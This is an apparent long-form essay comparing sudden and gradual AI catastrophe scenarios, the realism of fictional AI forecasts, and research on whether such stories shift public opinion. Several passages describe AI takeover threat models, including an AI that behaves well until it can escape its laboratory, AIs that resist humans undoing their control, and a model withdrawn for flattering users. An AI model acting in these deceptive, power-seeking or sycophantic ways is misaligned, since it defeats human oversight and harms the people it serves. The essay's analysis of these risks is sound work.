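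Readers have disagreed about whether the second story describes a sudden takeoff. One pointed to Christiano's phrase "a rapid phase transition". Another replied by comparing AI to an army that gains power over a president day by day. Suppose 10% of the soldiers would support a coup, the share rises by two points a month, and the plotters will act when they have half. Nothing unusual happens for twenty months, and then the president loses all control in an afternoon, although the army's power grew no faster that month than in any other.

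Ben Pace's *What Failure Looks Like: Distilling the Discussion* (2020) reaches the same view, that the AIs' abilities grow gradually but the turn against people is "fairly sudden and binary". By AI Impacts' method, this would be an enormous discontinuity in how much people control, if anyone could measure that, but not in any measure of ability.

If takeoff were fast enough, Christiano would expect something closer to the usual picture, with the same basic problems arising inside one laboratory instead of across the world. So Sable's story and Christiano's second one have much the same cause, because in both an AI behaves well until it no longer has to. In the slow version, millions of people work with such systems for years and see some of them fail, while a few engineers at Galvanic have one night with Sable.

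Even if millions of people witness a disaster unfolding, they might not be able to do much about it. In an interview with AXRP (2021), Christiano imagined a world that has delegated its work to the equivalent of 100 billion AI employees. People would have no other way to get the work done, and the AIs could stop anyone who tried to reverse the change. He said that almost everyone who does anything in that world, meaning mostly the AIs, would oppose reversing it.

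### When nobody needs people any more

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a disaster that doesn't require any AI to seek power. It argues that economies, governments and cultures serve people fairly well for two reasons. People steer these systems deliberately, by voting and by choosing what to buy, and the systems need people as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and officials. The second reason is easy to overlook because the systems have always needed people. AI could remove that need without any jump in ability, by becoming a cheaper or better replacement in one role after another.

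Suppose, for example, that a government collects 100 a year in taxes, 80 of it from wages. A general strike would cost it most of its income, so it has to keep workers reasonably content. After AI takes over most work, the government collects 300, only 10 of it from wages. A strike would now cost it about 3% of its income. The government could afford to treat its citizens better than before, but it has much less reason to. Kulveit and colleagues point to states funded by oil, which tend to depend less on their citizens and respond less to them.

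If the government taxed AI companies and shared out the money, it might well prevent poverty, but it would also make people dependent on the state just as the state stopped needing them. Kulveit and colleagues call this "shifting the burden". They expect the same problem if governments try to protect culture from AI, because a government that decides what its citizens may read and watch is harder to hold to account.

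Kulveit and colleagues quote an account of a "production web", imagined by Andrew Critch, an AI safety researcher, and Stuart Russell. In it, companies automate to work faster, then prefer to trade with other automated companies because those are faster too. People can't agree on when or how much to slow this down. Once the companies can supply one another with everything they need, they have no commercial reason to keep people alive, and eventually they do harm.

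A gradual story of disaster can still fit within the lifetime of someone who is thirty today. In 2024 Critch gave a 50% chance that people would hand over control of the Earth in this way and die out as a result. He put 40 of those 50 percentage points in the 2030s, with the last survivors dying in the 2040s.

| | Sable | *What failure looks like*, first story | *What failure looks like*, second story | *Gradual Disempowerment* |
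|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time from first sign to loss of control | None, since nobody sees a sign | No dates and no clear end point | A long period of small failures, then a rapid collapse | No dates; influence declines step by step |
| AIs and companies that matter | One AI at one company | Very many | Very many, which fail together | Most companies and governments |
| Warnings | Nothing that the engineers recognise | A vague sense that something is wrong, despite good statistics | Small disasters, perhaps never a medium-sized one | People earn and decide less, while the economy grows |
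| Who could still act | The company, before the test | Governments, if they accept falling behind | Anyone able to reduce dependence on AI before a crisis | Governments together, while they still need their citizens |
| What the reader fears | Missing the last chance without knowing it | Success on every chart while life gets worse | Machines that stop obeying when people can't do without them | Being unnecessary |

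### Slow decline and sudden collapse

A slow decline may also end quickly without any AI turning on people. The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh describes a build-up of smaller harms, such as manipulation, insecurity and economic disruption, which weaken society until one event makes it collapse for good. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) likewise defines gradual loss of control as an accumulation of less severe disruptions "until a critical event triggers a catastrophe", so "gradual" applies only to the period before the disaster.

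Petr Jedlička, a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, has another reason for thinking that the gradual stories are too smooth. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) finds that feedback in Kasirzadeh's account and *Gradual Disempowerment* only ever makes things worse. Society slides towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition, which he considers implausible given how people have behaved in the past. He expects conflict, some of it before the technology arrives, because people act on what they believe is coming. A financially sound bank can fail if enough customers believe it will and withdraw their money. Similarly, the expectation of superintelligence might cause a political upheaval in a year when AI improved no faster than usual.

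This is a fair criticism of a story in which people lose their jobs, their influence as voters and their leverage over the state but never riot. Kulveit and colleagues ask whether people would notice and coordinate to stop the process. They answer that companies would use their growing wealth to shape policy and opinion, and that a state with enough AI could predict and prevent unrest. That answer is much more convincing for the end of their story than for the beginning, when police officers and soldiers are still human and can refuse orders. Opposition in the early years could therefore change the outcome.

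But opposition doesn't guarantee a better outcome. Christiano's first story includes popular movements to rein in AI and governments that slow its development, but these efforts fail because other countries carry on. In his second, conflict between states is one of the shocks that could start the collapse. A political upheaval over AI might stop the handover of power, or it might be the emergency in which people discover how much they depend on machines they don't control.

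### Safeguards that fall behind

Smooth progress can also be dangerous for a reason unrelated to how societies react. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) compare what AI can do with what developers, governments and technical safeguards can control. If AI's abilities grow faster than this capacity for control, the balance worsens every year, even without a sudden jump.

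Suppose AI capability and the safeguards against it could both be measured in points. AI is at 100, and the safeguards can cope with anything up to 106. AI gains 10 points a year and the safeguards gain 8, so the margin shrinks by 2 points a year and lasts three years. If AI's pace doubles to 20 points a year while the safeguards improve as before, the margin shrinks by 12 points a year and lasts six months. Doubling the pace cuts the remaining time to a sixth because that time depends on the difference between the two rates. A sudden jump of six points would use up the margin in a day.

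Sienicki and Sienicki stress that no such points exist. They add that a widening gap doesn't prove anyone is in danger, since the safeguards may have plenty of margin left, and that a constant gap may already be unsafe. AI could also speed up the safeguards, for instance by testing other AI systems. Their argument therefore gives no date for a disaster, but it refutes the idea that progress is safe just because it is gradual.

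They also compare the time between important new abilities with the time an adequate response takes. If new abilities reach the public every four months and each needs a year of testing and rule-making, three more will have arrived by the time the first response is ready. Developers can avoid this by holding models back, and existing rules sometimes cover new abilities. But a developer has to choose to wait, and in most of these stories it has a competitor close behind.

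### Time to correct errors

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor are more optimistic about the same delays. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that people will adopt AI slowly, leaving time to correct errors. If hospitals need two years to find and fix a serious mistake, they can go through ten rounds of correction if they adopt AI over twenty years, but only one if they adopt it over three.

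Other writers' work supports this view. Jedlička borrows an image from the historian Alex Roland, who wrote that a technology opens a door but people decide whether to go through it. Sienicki and Sienicki note that people who hand a job to AI don't permanently lose control if they keep the right to decide and can replace the system. For example, a hospital can switch off its AI if it still employs doctors.

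Even Sable needs customers, though it looks like the clearest counterexample because an AI inside a laboratory doesn't have to wait for hospitals to adopt it. It becomes powerful because companies install it within days. If they had taken two years, Galvanic would have had two more years to notice something. The delay would have helped less if Galvanic had used Sable mainly for its own research, as OpenBrain uses Agent-3 in *AI 2027*.

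Christiano's stories are harder to answer, because ten rounds of correction help only if people can see the errors. In the first story, the charts look good. In the second, people correct the small errors so well that they never learn about the big one. A hospital would notice an AI that prescribed the wrong drug, but it would not notice a flaw that made the AI fail only in a national emergency.

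Kulveit and colleagues would probably accept that slow adoption gives people more time, since adoption causes the harm in their story. But they doubt that it will stay slow, and this seems to be the main point of disagreement. A company that insists on human approval for every decision will lose business to one that doesn't, and a country that keeps people in its army and civil service may fear a rival that automates both. If organisations can adopt AI slowly without falling behind, errors mostly remain correctable. If they can't, the slow period ends when AI becomes good enough to be worth the risk. Hospitals and courts face less of this pressure than banks or armies do, so both sides could be right about different parts of society.

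### Preparation and correction

Taking Sable seriously means wanting precautions before any sign of trouble, because in that story the signs come too late. *If the story started later, would the world be better prepared?*, also from the book's website, gives two examples. Governments could require laboratories that make DNA to check that they aren't producing anything known to be dangerous, and the world could make the internet much more secure. Yudkowsky and Soares add that extra time helps only if people use it to change course. They think measures like these two would make the world a little safer, but that preventing a disaster like Sable's will take much larger changes.

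A gradual decline leaves time for correction, but only if people can tell how far it has gone. Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking AI's share of the economy, the fraction of major business decisions that AI makes, and the complexity of laws, which indicates whether people can still understand them. They also suggest requiring human oversight of critical decisions and taxing AI revenue to pay for human participation in important sectors. They admit that most limits on AI's influence would be stopgaps, because the more a rule costs companies, the more they gain by evading it, and that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* also expects much of the work to come after AI is in use, in managing how society adopts it and making sure that people can still meet their basic needs.

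The two kinds of story also differ in what technical research can achieve. If Galvanic had known how to make an AI that reliably wanted what its makers wanted, Sable would have had no reason to escape. The same knowledge wouldn't prevent the disaster in *Gradual Disempowerment*, which can happen even if every AI does exactly what its owner asks.

Some precautions against one disaster could make the other more likely. A government that feared another Sable might put all advanced AI under its own control, so that it had only one laboratory to watch. It would then own the machines that do the country's work, and would need its citizens less than any government before it. Other measures help at either pace. A country that could run its power grid and hospitals without AI for a few months would be better placed in every one of these stories, though Christiano thinks it would take a large and expensive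 effort to reduce society's dependence on machines that might fail together.

The two ways of misjudging the pace of progress have unequal consequences. If a government prepares for a sudden disaster and progress turns out to be gradual, it has spent money early and perhaps delayed some useful products. If it plans to correct errors as they appear and control is lost overnight, it won't get another chance. This is a reason for some preparation even among people who think the Sable scenario is unlikely. It doesn't establish how much preparation is justified, and a long delay to a medicine that works also kills people.

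Correction also needs preparation. If Christiano is right that most people may never agree at any one moment that things have gone wrong, a government that waits for agreement will wait too long. It could instead decide now what it will do if, for example, AI makes more than a fifth of the lending decisions at its largest banks. The rule would then be in place while the people who have to enforce it still understand how the banks work.

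## What makes a fictional course of AI progress realistic?

Readers who call a story about AI realistic can mean that its machines could work, that its events are likely, or that its people and institutions behave like real ones. A story can do well on one standard and badly on another. The engineers in Brown's "Answer" make a god by soldering computers together, which is impossible, but the man who lunges for the switch does what most people would do. Although Chiang never explains how the digients in *The Lifecycle of Software Objects* think, the rest of the story is easy to believe because software companies do close and customers do get bored with virtual pets. Every step in *Gradual Disempowerment* has an ordinary economic cause, but Jedlička objects that the people in it hardly resist.

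The pace of AI progress doesn't by itself make a story realistic. A novel in which AI gets slightly better every year for forty years would be unrealistic if every hospital, court and army installed each new version in the week it appeared, because real hospitals don't buy anything that quickly. A novel in which one laboratory gets three years ahead overnight could be more convincing, if the author explained why nobody else had made the discovery. AI Impacts found ten century-sized jumps in the history of technology, so a jump isn't unrealistic in itself.

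Probability matters more in a scenario than in a novel, because nobody expects a novel to come true. Kokotajlo and colleagues, who wrote *AI 2027*, said they were highly uncertain and hoped their story would "rhyme with reality" enough to help people prepare. Readers can apply the standard Kokotajlo set himself in 2021 and ask whether any equally detailed story is clearly more likely.

### Why detail misleads

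In July 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman questioned 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul, most of them professional analysts. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another group estimated the probability of both a Soviet invasion of Poland and such a suspension. *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1983) reports average estimates of 0.14% for the suspension and 0.47% for the invasion and suspension together.

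The longer story can't be more likely than the shorter one, because relations are suspended every time both events happen. But the professional analysts who read the longer story gave it more than three times the probability that others gave the shorter one. Psychologists call this mistake the conjunction fallacy. Each analyst saw only one version, so none of them could notice the contradiction.

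The invasion makes the story more convincing because it gives a reason for the suspension. Tversky and Kahneman suggest that people naturally ask how likely a suspension would be after an invasion, and that this higher figure raises their estimate for the two events together. In another experiment that supports this, they asked students whether a man was more likely to have had a heart attack, or to have had a heart attack and be over 55. The second answer can't be right, but 58% chose it. When the question combined one man's heart attack with an unrelated man's age, only 29% made the mistake.

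Stories about AI are full of details that explain why events happen. "China steals a model, the leading American company skips its safety tests to stay ahead, and it loses control of its AI in 2028" is easier to imagine than "A company loses control of its AI in 2028", but it must be less likely because it requires more things to happen. In *Burdensome Details*, Yudkowsky recommends asking where each specific detail in a forecast came from. His example is an arms race in which the forecaster claims to know that the other country will be China.

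Small doubts also add up. Suppose a story has eight steps, and each is 85% likely if the earlier ones have happened. A reader will find each step believable, but the chance that all eight happen is 0.85⁸, or about 27%.

Critics can make the opposite mistake and treat 27% as the probability of the ending. In the other 73% of cases, events depart from the story at some point. If half of those cases still reach the same ending, its probability is about 64%. Showing that *AI 2027* is unlikely as written therefore does not show that superintelligence is unlikely.

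Tversky and Kahneman thought scenarios could stimulate the imagination, show that an outcome is feasible and help to set limits on its probability. But they objected to using scenarios as the main way of estimating probabilities.

### Fiction as evidence

Yudkowsky's *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence* (2007) warns against reasoning from invented cases as if somebody had observed them. When he brought up advanced AI, more than half the time people first mentioned *The Terminator*, *The Matrix* or Asimov's robots. If he asked them to suppose that someone built a very smart AI, they would ask whether that hadn't led to nuclear war in *The Terminator*, just as they might have cited the fall of a fourteenth-century Italian city-state. Viewers evidently didn't take the Terminator films as prophecy, since none of them hid in a fallout shelter on 29 August 1997, the date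 of the films' nuclear war.

Yudkowsky also caught himself treating fiction as evidence. In a discussion about whether connecting brains to computers would make people much more intelligent, someone cited a character in Vinge's *Marooned in Realtime* who had the best equipment but didn't seem very powerful. Yudkowsky replied indignantly that the character had lost most of his hardware, then realised he was defending the abilities of a fictional person.

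He argues partly that entertaining stories are a biased selection. He quotes Bostrom, who asked when anyone had last seen a film in which humanity suddenly goes extinct without warning. That may be much more likely than a heroic victory over robot warriors, but it wouldn't be much fun to watch. The same selection affects pace, because a film lasts about two hours and its AI usually has to become dangerous quickly. Viewers therefore learn nothing from such films about how long a real takeoff would last.

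Yudkowsky thought that correcting for these biases wouldn't be enough, because a storyteller has to commit to every detail. A forecaster can give one outcome 30% and another 45%, or admit to not knowing. He wrote a parody in which the hero carries a titanium sword with 30% probability and an iron crowbar with 20%. A novelist has to choose one weapon, and readers can't tell whether the author was certain or chose at random.

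Wei Dai replied in *Fictional Evidence vs. Fictional Insight* that stories can give readers insight even if they can't give them much evidence. Unlike a perfect reasoner, real people haven't considered every possibility, so a story may introduce them to one that deserves some weight. One commenter answered that in a sane world people would learn of such possibilities from serious analysis, because the setting of an entertaining story only has to be weakly plausible.

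Sarma and colleagues are closer to Dai. They point out that extending a trend can't predict a break in it, and they credit science fiction with exploring cyberspace, social media and the attention economy before any of these existed. But three successes are little help in judging how far to trust the next prediction without a count of the inventions that novelists explored and nobody built.

Writing a story can also test whether a forecast is coherent. Suppose a forecaster expects AI to do half of all office work by 2030 and unemployment to stay at 5%. Anyone who turns this forecast into a story has to decide what a fifty-year-old insurance clerk does after her department closes. The writer may find that the forecast depends on millions of new jobs that the forecaster never mentioned.

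*What 2026 looks like* quotes Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, who wanted someone to write a history that gave the size of the world economy in every year up to an intelligence explosion. He said he couldn't write a consistent one "for anything except a ridiculously fast takeoff". This may be a sign that slower takeoffs are less plausible than their defenders think, or just that they are harder to write. The writer of a fifteen-year story has to keep wages, elections, wars and chip factories consistent throughout, while most of these would hardly change during a one-week takeoff. Kokotajlo struggled even with five years, and he sometimes kept an event that seemed implausible because he couldn't think of a better one.

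If many people try to write a consistent story in which a forecast comes true and nobody can, that is evidence against the forecast. One consistent story is much weaker evidence for it, because somebody else may be able to write an equally consistent story in which the opposite happens.

### A story without surprises

Soon after *AI 2027* appeared, Max Harms reviewed it month by month in *Thoughts on AI 2027*. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published the post in a series in which researchers speak only for themselves. Harms found the scenario impressive, and in his own most likely timeline people lose control of the Earth in 2028, but he called the story "unrealistically smooth".

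His examples of what might interrupt it include tariffs on AI chips, a major terrorist attack, a war over Taiwan and the discovery that an important chief executive is a criminal. Each is unlikely in a given year, so a story written one likely step at a time leaves them out, as it does long delays. Tversky and Kahneman described this bias in 1983, writing that scenarios favour an outcome reached through a series of likely steps, such as a plan's success, over an equally probable one that can come about in many unlikely ways, such as its failure.

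Suppose thirty unrelated surprises each have a 5% chance of happening before the story ends. The chance that none of them happens is 0.95³⁰, or about 21%. The chance that one particular surprise happens and the other 29 don't is only about 1%. The story without surprises is therefore nineteen times as likely as any particular story with exactly one surprise. But the chance that at least one surprise happens is still 79%.

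Adding a few strange events would, as Harms says, make the scenario more realistic in its strangeness but less realistic in its particulars, since those events probably won't happen. A writer could still add one and explain in a note that it stands for whatever really goes wrong, or publish several versions with different surprises. Harms mainly changes the date. In the most likely single story, people lose control at the end of 2027, but he puts the median date for this around 2030 or 2031. He predicted that people would look back on *AI 2027* as too fast, and wished that the team had warned about this more visibly.

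Harms puts the median later because he thinks surprises can delay AI more than they can speed it up. A breakthrough in hardware might save some time, but firm regulation or the collapse of civilisation could delay AI far longer. He is probably right about the largest surprises. Ordinary ones are a weaker reason for a later date, because the trends that forecasters extend already include the effects of some setbacks. METR's time horizons go back to 2019, so they cover a pandemic, a chip shortage and American export controls. At least one later surprise was in the opposite direction, when progress sped up in 2026 by more than Kokotajlo had thought likely.

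### Seven requirements

Harms's comments on *AI 2027* and the events of 2025 and 2026 suggest seven things that a believable course of AI progress needs.

The AI should be brilliant at some things and poor at others. Developers make the fastest progress on tasks that a computer can check, so there is no reason to expect all abilities to improve together. In 2026 AI transformed mathematical research, while OpenAI's agents still needed help with some research tasks that take a person less than fifteen minutes. Harms makes a similar point when he compares the claim that AI will have "fully" automated programming by March 2027 to saying that people travel everywhere by car. He expects engineers to keep writing tests and reading a lot of the code.

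There should also be a delay between invention and use, because people have to find out what a system is good for, learn to trust it and change how they work. OpenAI's agent could book a trip in 2025 but struggled to attract users. Price can add to the delay. Harms expects the best models of mid-2027 to cost thousands of dollars a month at full strength, so most people will see only demonstrations. Some of these could be fake, and others will show how stupid the models can be.

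Companies use new models before they sell them, as Anthropic did with the three that METR described, so a realistic story should hide some progress from the public. But a writer shouldn't make secrecy too easy. Harms doubts that a company could keep a great success quiet for long, because it needs to impress investors and potential employees, and people love to talk about success. A writer who has a thousand employees keep a secret for a year should explain how they manage it.

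A realistic story usually needs several competitors, because a company with no close rival has time to stop and check its work. Kokotajlo and colleagues invented OpenBrain to avoid singling out a real company, and gave it a lead of several months. Harms calls that lead very wrong. He thinks the real leading companies are much closer together and will stay that way, because researchers change jobs, chat at parties and publish their results, and spies steal some of the rest. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI more than doubled Anthropic's best score on the ARC-AGI-3 puzzles within about six weeks.

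Some things should go wrong, even for the leading company. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT, and began to withdraw the update three days later because it flattered users too much. In July the company postponed the release of a publicly downloadable model, saying the model needed more safety tests, and released it in August. Neither event changed the course of AI. A story should include a few setbacks like these, because it looks contrived if every setback matters to the plot.

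In a realistic story, the public reacts slowly and in different ways, sometimes to the wrong thing. Harms distrusts stories in which a country suddenly "wakes up" to AI. He says that even after ChatGPT, most people concluded only that AI is probably important and thought no further about it. In *What 2026 looks like*, researchers discover that some AIs will press a button to kill all humans. This shocks nobody, because other tests show AIs refusing to press it. Real reactions can be harder to predict. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with the more capable GPT-5 in August 2025, many users protested because they had grown attached to the old model, and OpenAI soon brought it back for paying customers. A novelist imagining that launch in advance would probably have written about fear of the new model.

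If AI makes a sudden jump, the story should state the cause, or readers will wonder why nobody else got there first. The cause can be as simple as a much bigger model, which is probably why Claude Mythos Preview beat Anthropic's trend. *Terminator 2* at least explains its jump with an impossible chip, but *Colossus* gives no explanation.

A short story has no room for all seven, and leaving one out does little harm unless the plot depends on its absence. The plot of *AI 2027* depends on having a single American leader. If a second American company were only a few weeks behind, stopping Agent-4 might accomplish very little, and OpenBrain's committee would need to negotiate with that company first.

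### The same breakthrough told twice

Suppose an invented company called Larkfield is teaching AI to learn office jobs from recordings of people at work. In January 2028 its AI needs 10,000 hours of recordings to learn how to assess insurance claims, and this figure has been halving every four months. Both versions of the story end with an AI that needs about 20 hours. Getting there takes nine halvings, which would be three years on the existing trend.

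In the gradual version, the trend continues. Two rivals match each of Larkfield's improvements within weeks. During 2028 only the largest insurers have enough recordings to use the method. By January 2029 the AI needs 1,250 hours of recordings, which medium-sized firms can supply. A year later it needs about 160 hours, a month of one employee's work, and some employees refuse to be recorded. By January 2031 the AI can learn a job from half a week of recordings, and unions, insurers and courts have been fighting about it for two years.

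In the sudden version, on a Monday in January 2028, the AI needs 10,000 hours of recordings. A Larkfield engineer changes how the model stores what it has learned, and by Friday it needs 20 hours. Nine people know about the change. The company first uses the method on its own programming and accounts, since it already has recordings of that work. An insurer becomes the first outside customer in June. In August, one of the nine takes a job with a rival, and the news gets out.

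By AI Impacts' measure, the sudden version contains a jump of about three years' progress, which would probably put every rival out of business. A writer has to explain different things in each version.

| | Gradual version | Sudden version |
|---|---|---|
| The technology | Why improvements keep coming for three years after the easy ones are gone | Why one change was worth nine halvings, and why nobody had tried it |
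| Earlier versions | Why an AI that needed 160 hours hadn't already changed most offices | Why no half-working version came first |
| Competitors | How the rivals keep up so closely | How soon the rivals can copy the method, and what Larkfield does before then |
| Secrecy | Whether Larkfield has better models than it sells | How nine people keep quiet for seven months |
| Setbacks | Why no law, lawsuit or shortage breaks the trend | Why the method works outside the laboratory at the first attempt |
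| Use | Which firms adopt it first, and what delays the others | Why most offices look the same in the summer of 2028 |
| Public reaction | What people did with three years of warning | What people do when they learn that the change has already happened |

One answer can deal with several of these questions. In the sudden version, the new method might work only in models above a certain size, and Larkfield might have just finished the first model that large. This would explain why nobody had discovered the method before, why no weaker version came first, and why rivals can't copy it until they build models of that size.

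In the gradual version, the hardest thing to explain is why three years of warning made so little difference. Perhaps each improvement creates a new group that would lose money if the government banned the method. Large insurers come first, then smaller firms, then customers with cheaper policies. Opposition to the method also grows, but it always lags behind support.

The sudden version also has to explain what happens between 2028 and 2031. Larkfield's customers still have to rewrite contracts, satisfy regulators and decide who is responsible when the AI rejects a valid claim. A novelist could follow the sudden discovery with a slow second half, in which most offices take years to adopt an AI that can learn almost any office job in half a week.

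## Do such stories, and the pace they depict, change public views of AI risk?

A reader could find both versions of the Larkfield story believable but be frightened by only one. Campaigners and scenario writers often assume that a story can change what people think about AI, and that the pace it depicts matters. Researchers have tested several times whether such material changes people's views, though mostly with headlines, articles and talks instead of stories, and they have hardly tested whether the pace matters.

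### Science fiction and attitudes to AI

In 2018 the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of sciences, published a review of AI stories with the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence. The review warned that popular stories in English swing between extreme hope and fear and too often give AI a human body, which could leave public debate badly informed. It drew on workshops with experts, so it is better evidence of how experts thought stories affect audiences than of the stories' actual effects.

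A year later Stephen Cave, Kate Coughlan and Kanta Dihal published a survey of just over a thousand people in the UK. It described eight common ideas about AI, four hopeful and four fearful, and asked people how they felt about each. Only two, that AI will make life easier and that it will extend life, caused more excitement than concern. A quarter of the respondents thought AI meant robots. They may well have got this idea from films, but the survey couldn't show where anyone's beliefs came from.

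Although science fiction often depicts killer robots, surveys don't always find that people who watch it are more negative about AI. Brewer, Cuddy and colleagues (2024), in *Artists or art thieves?*, surveyed 1,035 Americans about AI programs that generate images and found that people who watched science fiction were more likely to support these programs. This doesn't show that the films made viewers more supportive of AI, because people who already like technology probably watch more science fiction.

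*The Social Impact of AI and Robot Representations in Science Fiction*, a Hungarian review of English-language research up to 2025, concludes that science fiction gives people shared references for thinking about AI, but that its effect on the public is complex and depends heavily on context. One person who has seen *The Terminator* may say "this is how Skynet starts" while another says "relax, this isn't Skynet", so we can infer little about whether people will worry about AI from the fact that they have seen the film.

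### Experiments with warnings

Experiments avoid the problem that people choose what they watch, because researchers assign the texts at random. In 2016 Kurt Braddock and James Price Dillard combined several dozen experiments on persuasion by stories, most of them unrelated to AI. On average, a story moved people's beliefs towards the view it presented by about a third of a standard deviation. At that size of effect, a randomly chosen person who had read the story would hold that view more strongly than a randomly chosen person who hadn't about 60% of the time, compared with 50% if stories had no effect.

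The largest experiments on AI risk used news headlines. Hoes and Gilardi recruited 10,800 people in the United States and Britain for the three studies in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). Some participants saw five headlines, with short opening texts, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Others saw headlines about AI's present-day harms or its benefits, and a control group saw none.

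The headlines about existential risk made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. On a ten-point scale, ratings in the third study rose by 0.31 points, but this could have been chance once Hoes and Gilardi allowed for the number of tests they had run. These effects are small, but people read only five headlines.

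In the same experiments, Hoes and Gilardi found no consistent sign that stories of AI catastrophe distract people from current issues. Even straight after reading about catastrophe, people still rated AI as more likely to cause bias, misinformation and job losses than to cause a catastrophe. Distraction is a common complaint about such stories, and experts interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* said that the dominant ones draw public attention away from what AI can do now and from the pressing issues of the day. Years of films and news coverage may still have an effect that one set of headlines doesn't.

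Longer texts may change views more. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, gave 97 Americans excerpts from three articles about catastrophic AI risk, one of which compared AI's power to that of nuclear weapons. Afterwards the readers viewed AI's effect on society less positively and had less confidence in safety testing. The result for their views on whether people would lose control of AI was inconclusive, which is surprising given what they had just read. Their expectations about AI replacing workers hardly changed.

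Hou and colleagues measured these changes by comparing readers' answers before and after they read the warnings, without subtracting the change in a group that hadn't read them. They also asked different questions about safety testing the second time, which could explain part of the change in those answers. The result on AI's effect on society is more reliable, since that question stayed the same and the change was very clear.

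A talk about the book that contains the Sable story had a similar effect. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports surveys of the audience before and after the event, held at Harvard in March 2026. Soares, who co-wrote the book, spoke for about 13 minutes, then discussed objections with Greg Kestin, a Harvard physics teacher, and took questions. Attendees estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly permanent if companies went ahead largely unimpeded. Among the 89 who answered both times, the average rose from 50.5% to 56.9%.

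Most respondents (54) gave the same answer both times, while 29 became more worried and six became less worried. Of the 15 who had heard only a little about the subject, nine became more worried and none became less worried. Of the ten who called themselves experts, none became more worried and two became less worried. This may be because newcomers had more to learn from the arguments, though ten experts are too few to show much.

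The audience was unusually worried before the talk, with a median estimate of around 50%, whereas AI researchers had given a median of 5% to a similar question in 2023. Soares, the speaker, also co-authored the study, and people answered straight after hearing him, so some may have felt they ought to be more worried. Nobody checked whether they were still more worried a month later.

Making a risk feel close may be easier than making it seem likely. *The As-If Machine* (2026) describes two experiments in which people worked with an AI to imagine how a distant policy risk would affect their own lives. The AI supplied the structure and physical details, while participants added the emotions. The risk then felt closer to them than to people who had read an expert's description, by 0.36 standard deviations in one experiment and 0.38 in the other.

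The experiments were about science funding and satellites, so we can't assume the results apply to AI risk. Vivid details can draw readers in, but the experiments also showed that readers may reject them. One participant objected that it was unrealistic for people everywhere to wait 14 months for medical care. Others accepted the waits but didn't believe that science funding was the cause.

Changing a belief is different from getting someone to act. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) showed 1,063 Americans short messages about AI, four at a time, drawn from 18 messages on six themes. They asked which would be most and least likely to make people do something, such as sign a petition. Messages about jobs ranked highest, followed by those about children, and messages about extinction ranked last.

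This ranking suggests that a campaigner with one minute of someone's time should talk about jobs. It doesn't show that warnings about extinction fail, because one message has to rank last even if they all work, so it is compatible with the finding that such warnings raise concern. Trippenbach and colleagues want to mobilise the public, which gave them a practical reason to look for the best message. They tested slogans, which are very different from a novel.

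### Stories that reached officials

A story can influence policy without persuading the public if it reaches the right person. In June 1983 President Ronald Reagan watched *WarGames*, in which a teenager breaks into a military computer and nearly starts a nuclear war. A few days later he asked General John Vessey, the country's top military officer, whether something like that could really happen. Vessey looked into it and reported that the problem was much worse than the President thought. In September 1984 Reagan signed a directive on the security of government computer systems.

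The film led Reagan to ask a question he might not have asked otherwise, but he acted only after experts had confirmed that there was a problem. His directive covered the part of the plot they could confirm, people breaking into computers, and not the computer that can't tell a game from a war. It would be hard to find a better example of a story influencing policy, but presidents watch many films and sign few directives because of them, so one should hesitate to generalise from this case.

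Warnings about AI have reached officials without a story. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) report that Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, repeated a warning about "the risk of extinction from AI" in a speech to the European Parliament in September 2023. The warning came from a one-sentence Center for AI Safety statement that many prominent scientists and executives had signed. The center also helped draft a Californian bill on catastrophic risks, which the state's governor vetoed. Bareis and colleagues think such warnings draw lawmakers away from present harms, so they have a reason to emphasise the warnings' influence, but the speech and the bill are matters of record.

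Vice President JD Vance said in a May 2025 interview that he had read *AI 2027*. Two months later the administration published its AI Action Plan, which Trippenbach and colleagues cite as an example of policy that favours acceleration over reducing risk. The scenario may have made no difference to the plan. It could also have had an unintended effect, because a reader worried mainly about China could take a story about a two-month lead as a reason to go faster.

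### Does the pace make a difference?

Pace probably matters to readers, since it matters to the people who argue about AI for a living. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) uses language models to break down the arguments of guests on the Lex Fridman podcast. It compares Yann LeCun, an AI researcher who thinks the risks are manageable, with Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks controlling superintelligence is impossible in the long run. Both treat human extinction as unacceptable and agree about what AI can do today, but they disagree about what will happen next, including how fast new capabilities will arrive and whether people could recover from a failure.

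A story that changed a reader's mind about how fast AI capabilities will arrive might therefore also change her mind about the risk. But no published experiment seems to have given people gradual and sudden versions of the same AI story and compared their reactions. If one exists, the people who make confident claims about sudden or gradual stories don't cite it.

In the experiment closest to this question, run in March 2024, the political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang told three groups of Americans that experts expected AI to threaten a wide range of jobs by 2026, 2030 or 2060, and gave a fourth group no date. According to UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025), 2,440 people took part. Being told any of the dates made people somewhat more concerned about losing jobs to technology, but an earlier date generally didn't raise concern more than a later one. None of the dates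 changed people's views on retraining, a universal basic income or limits on automation.

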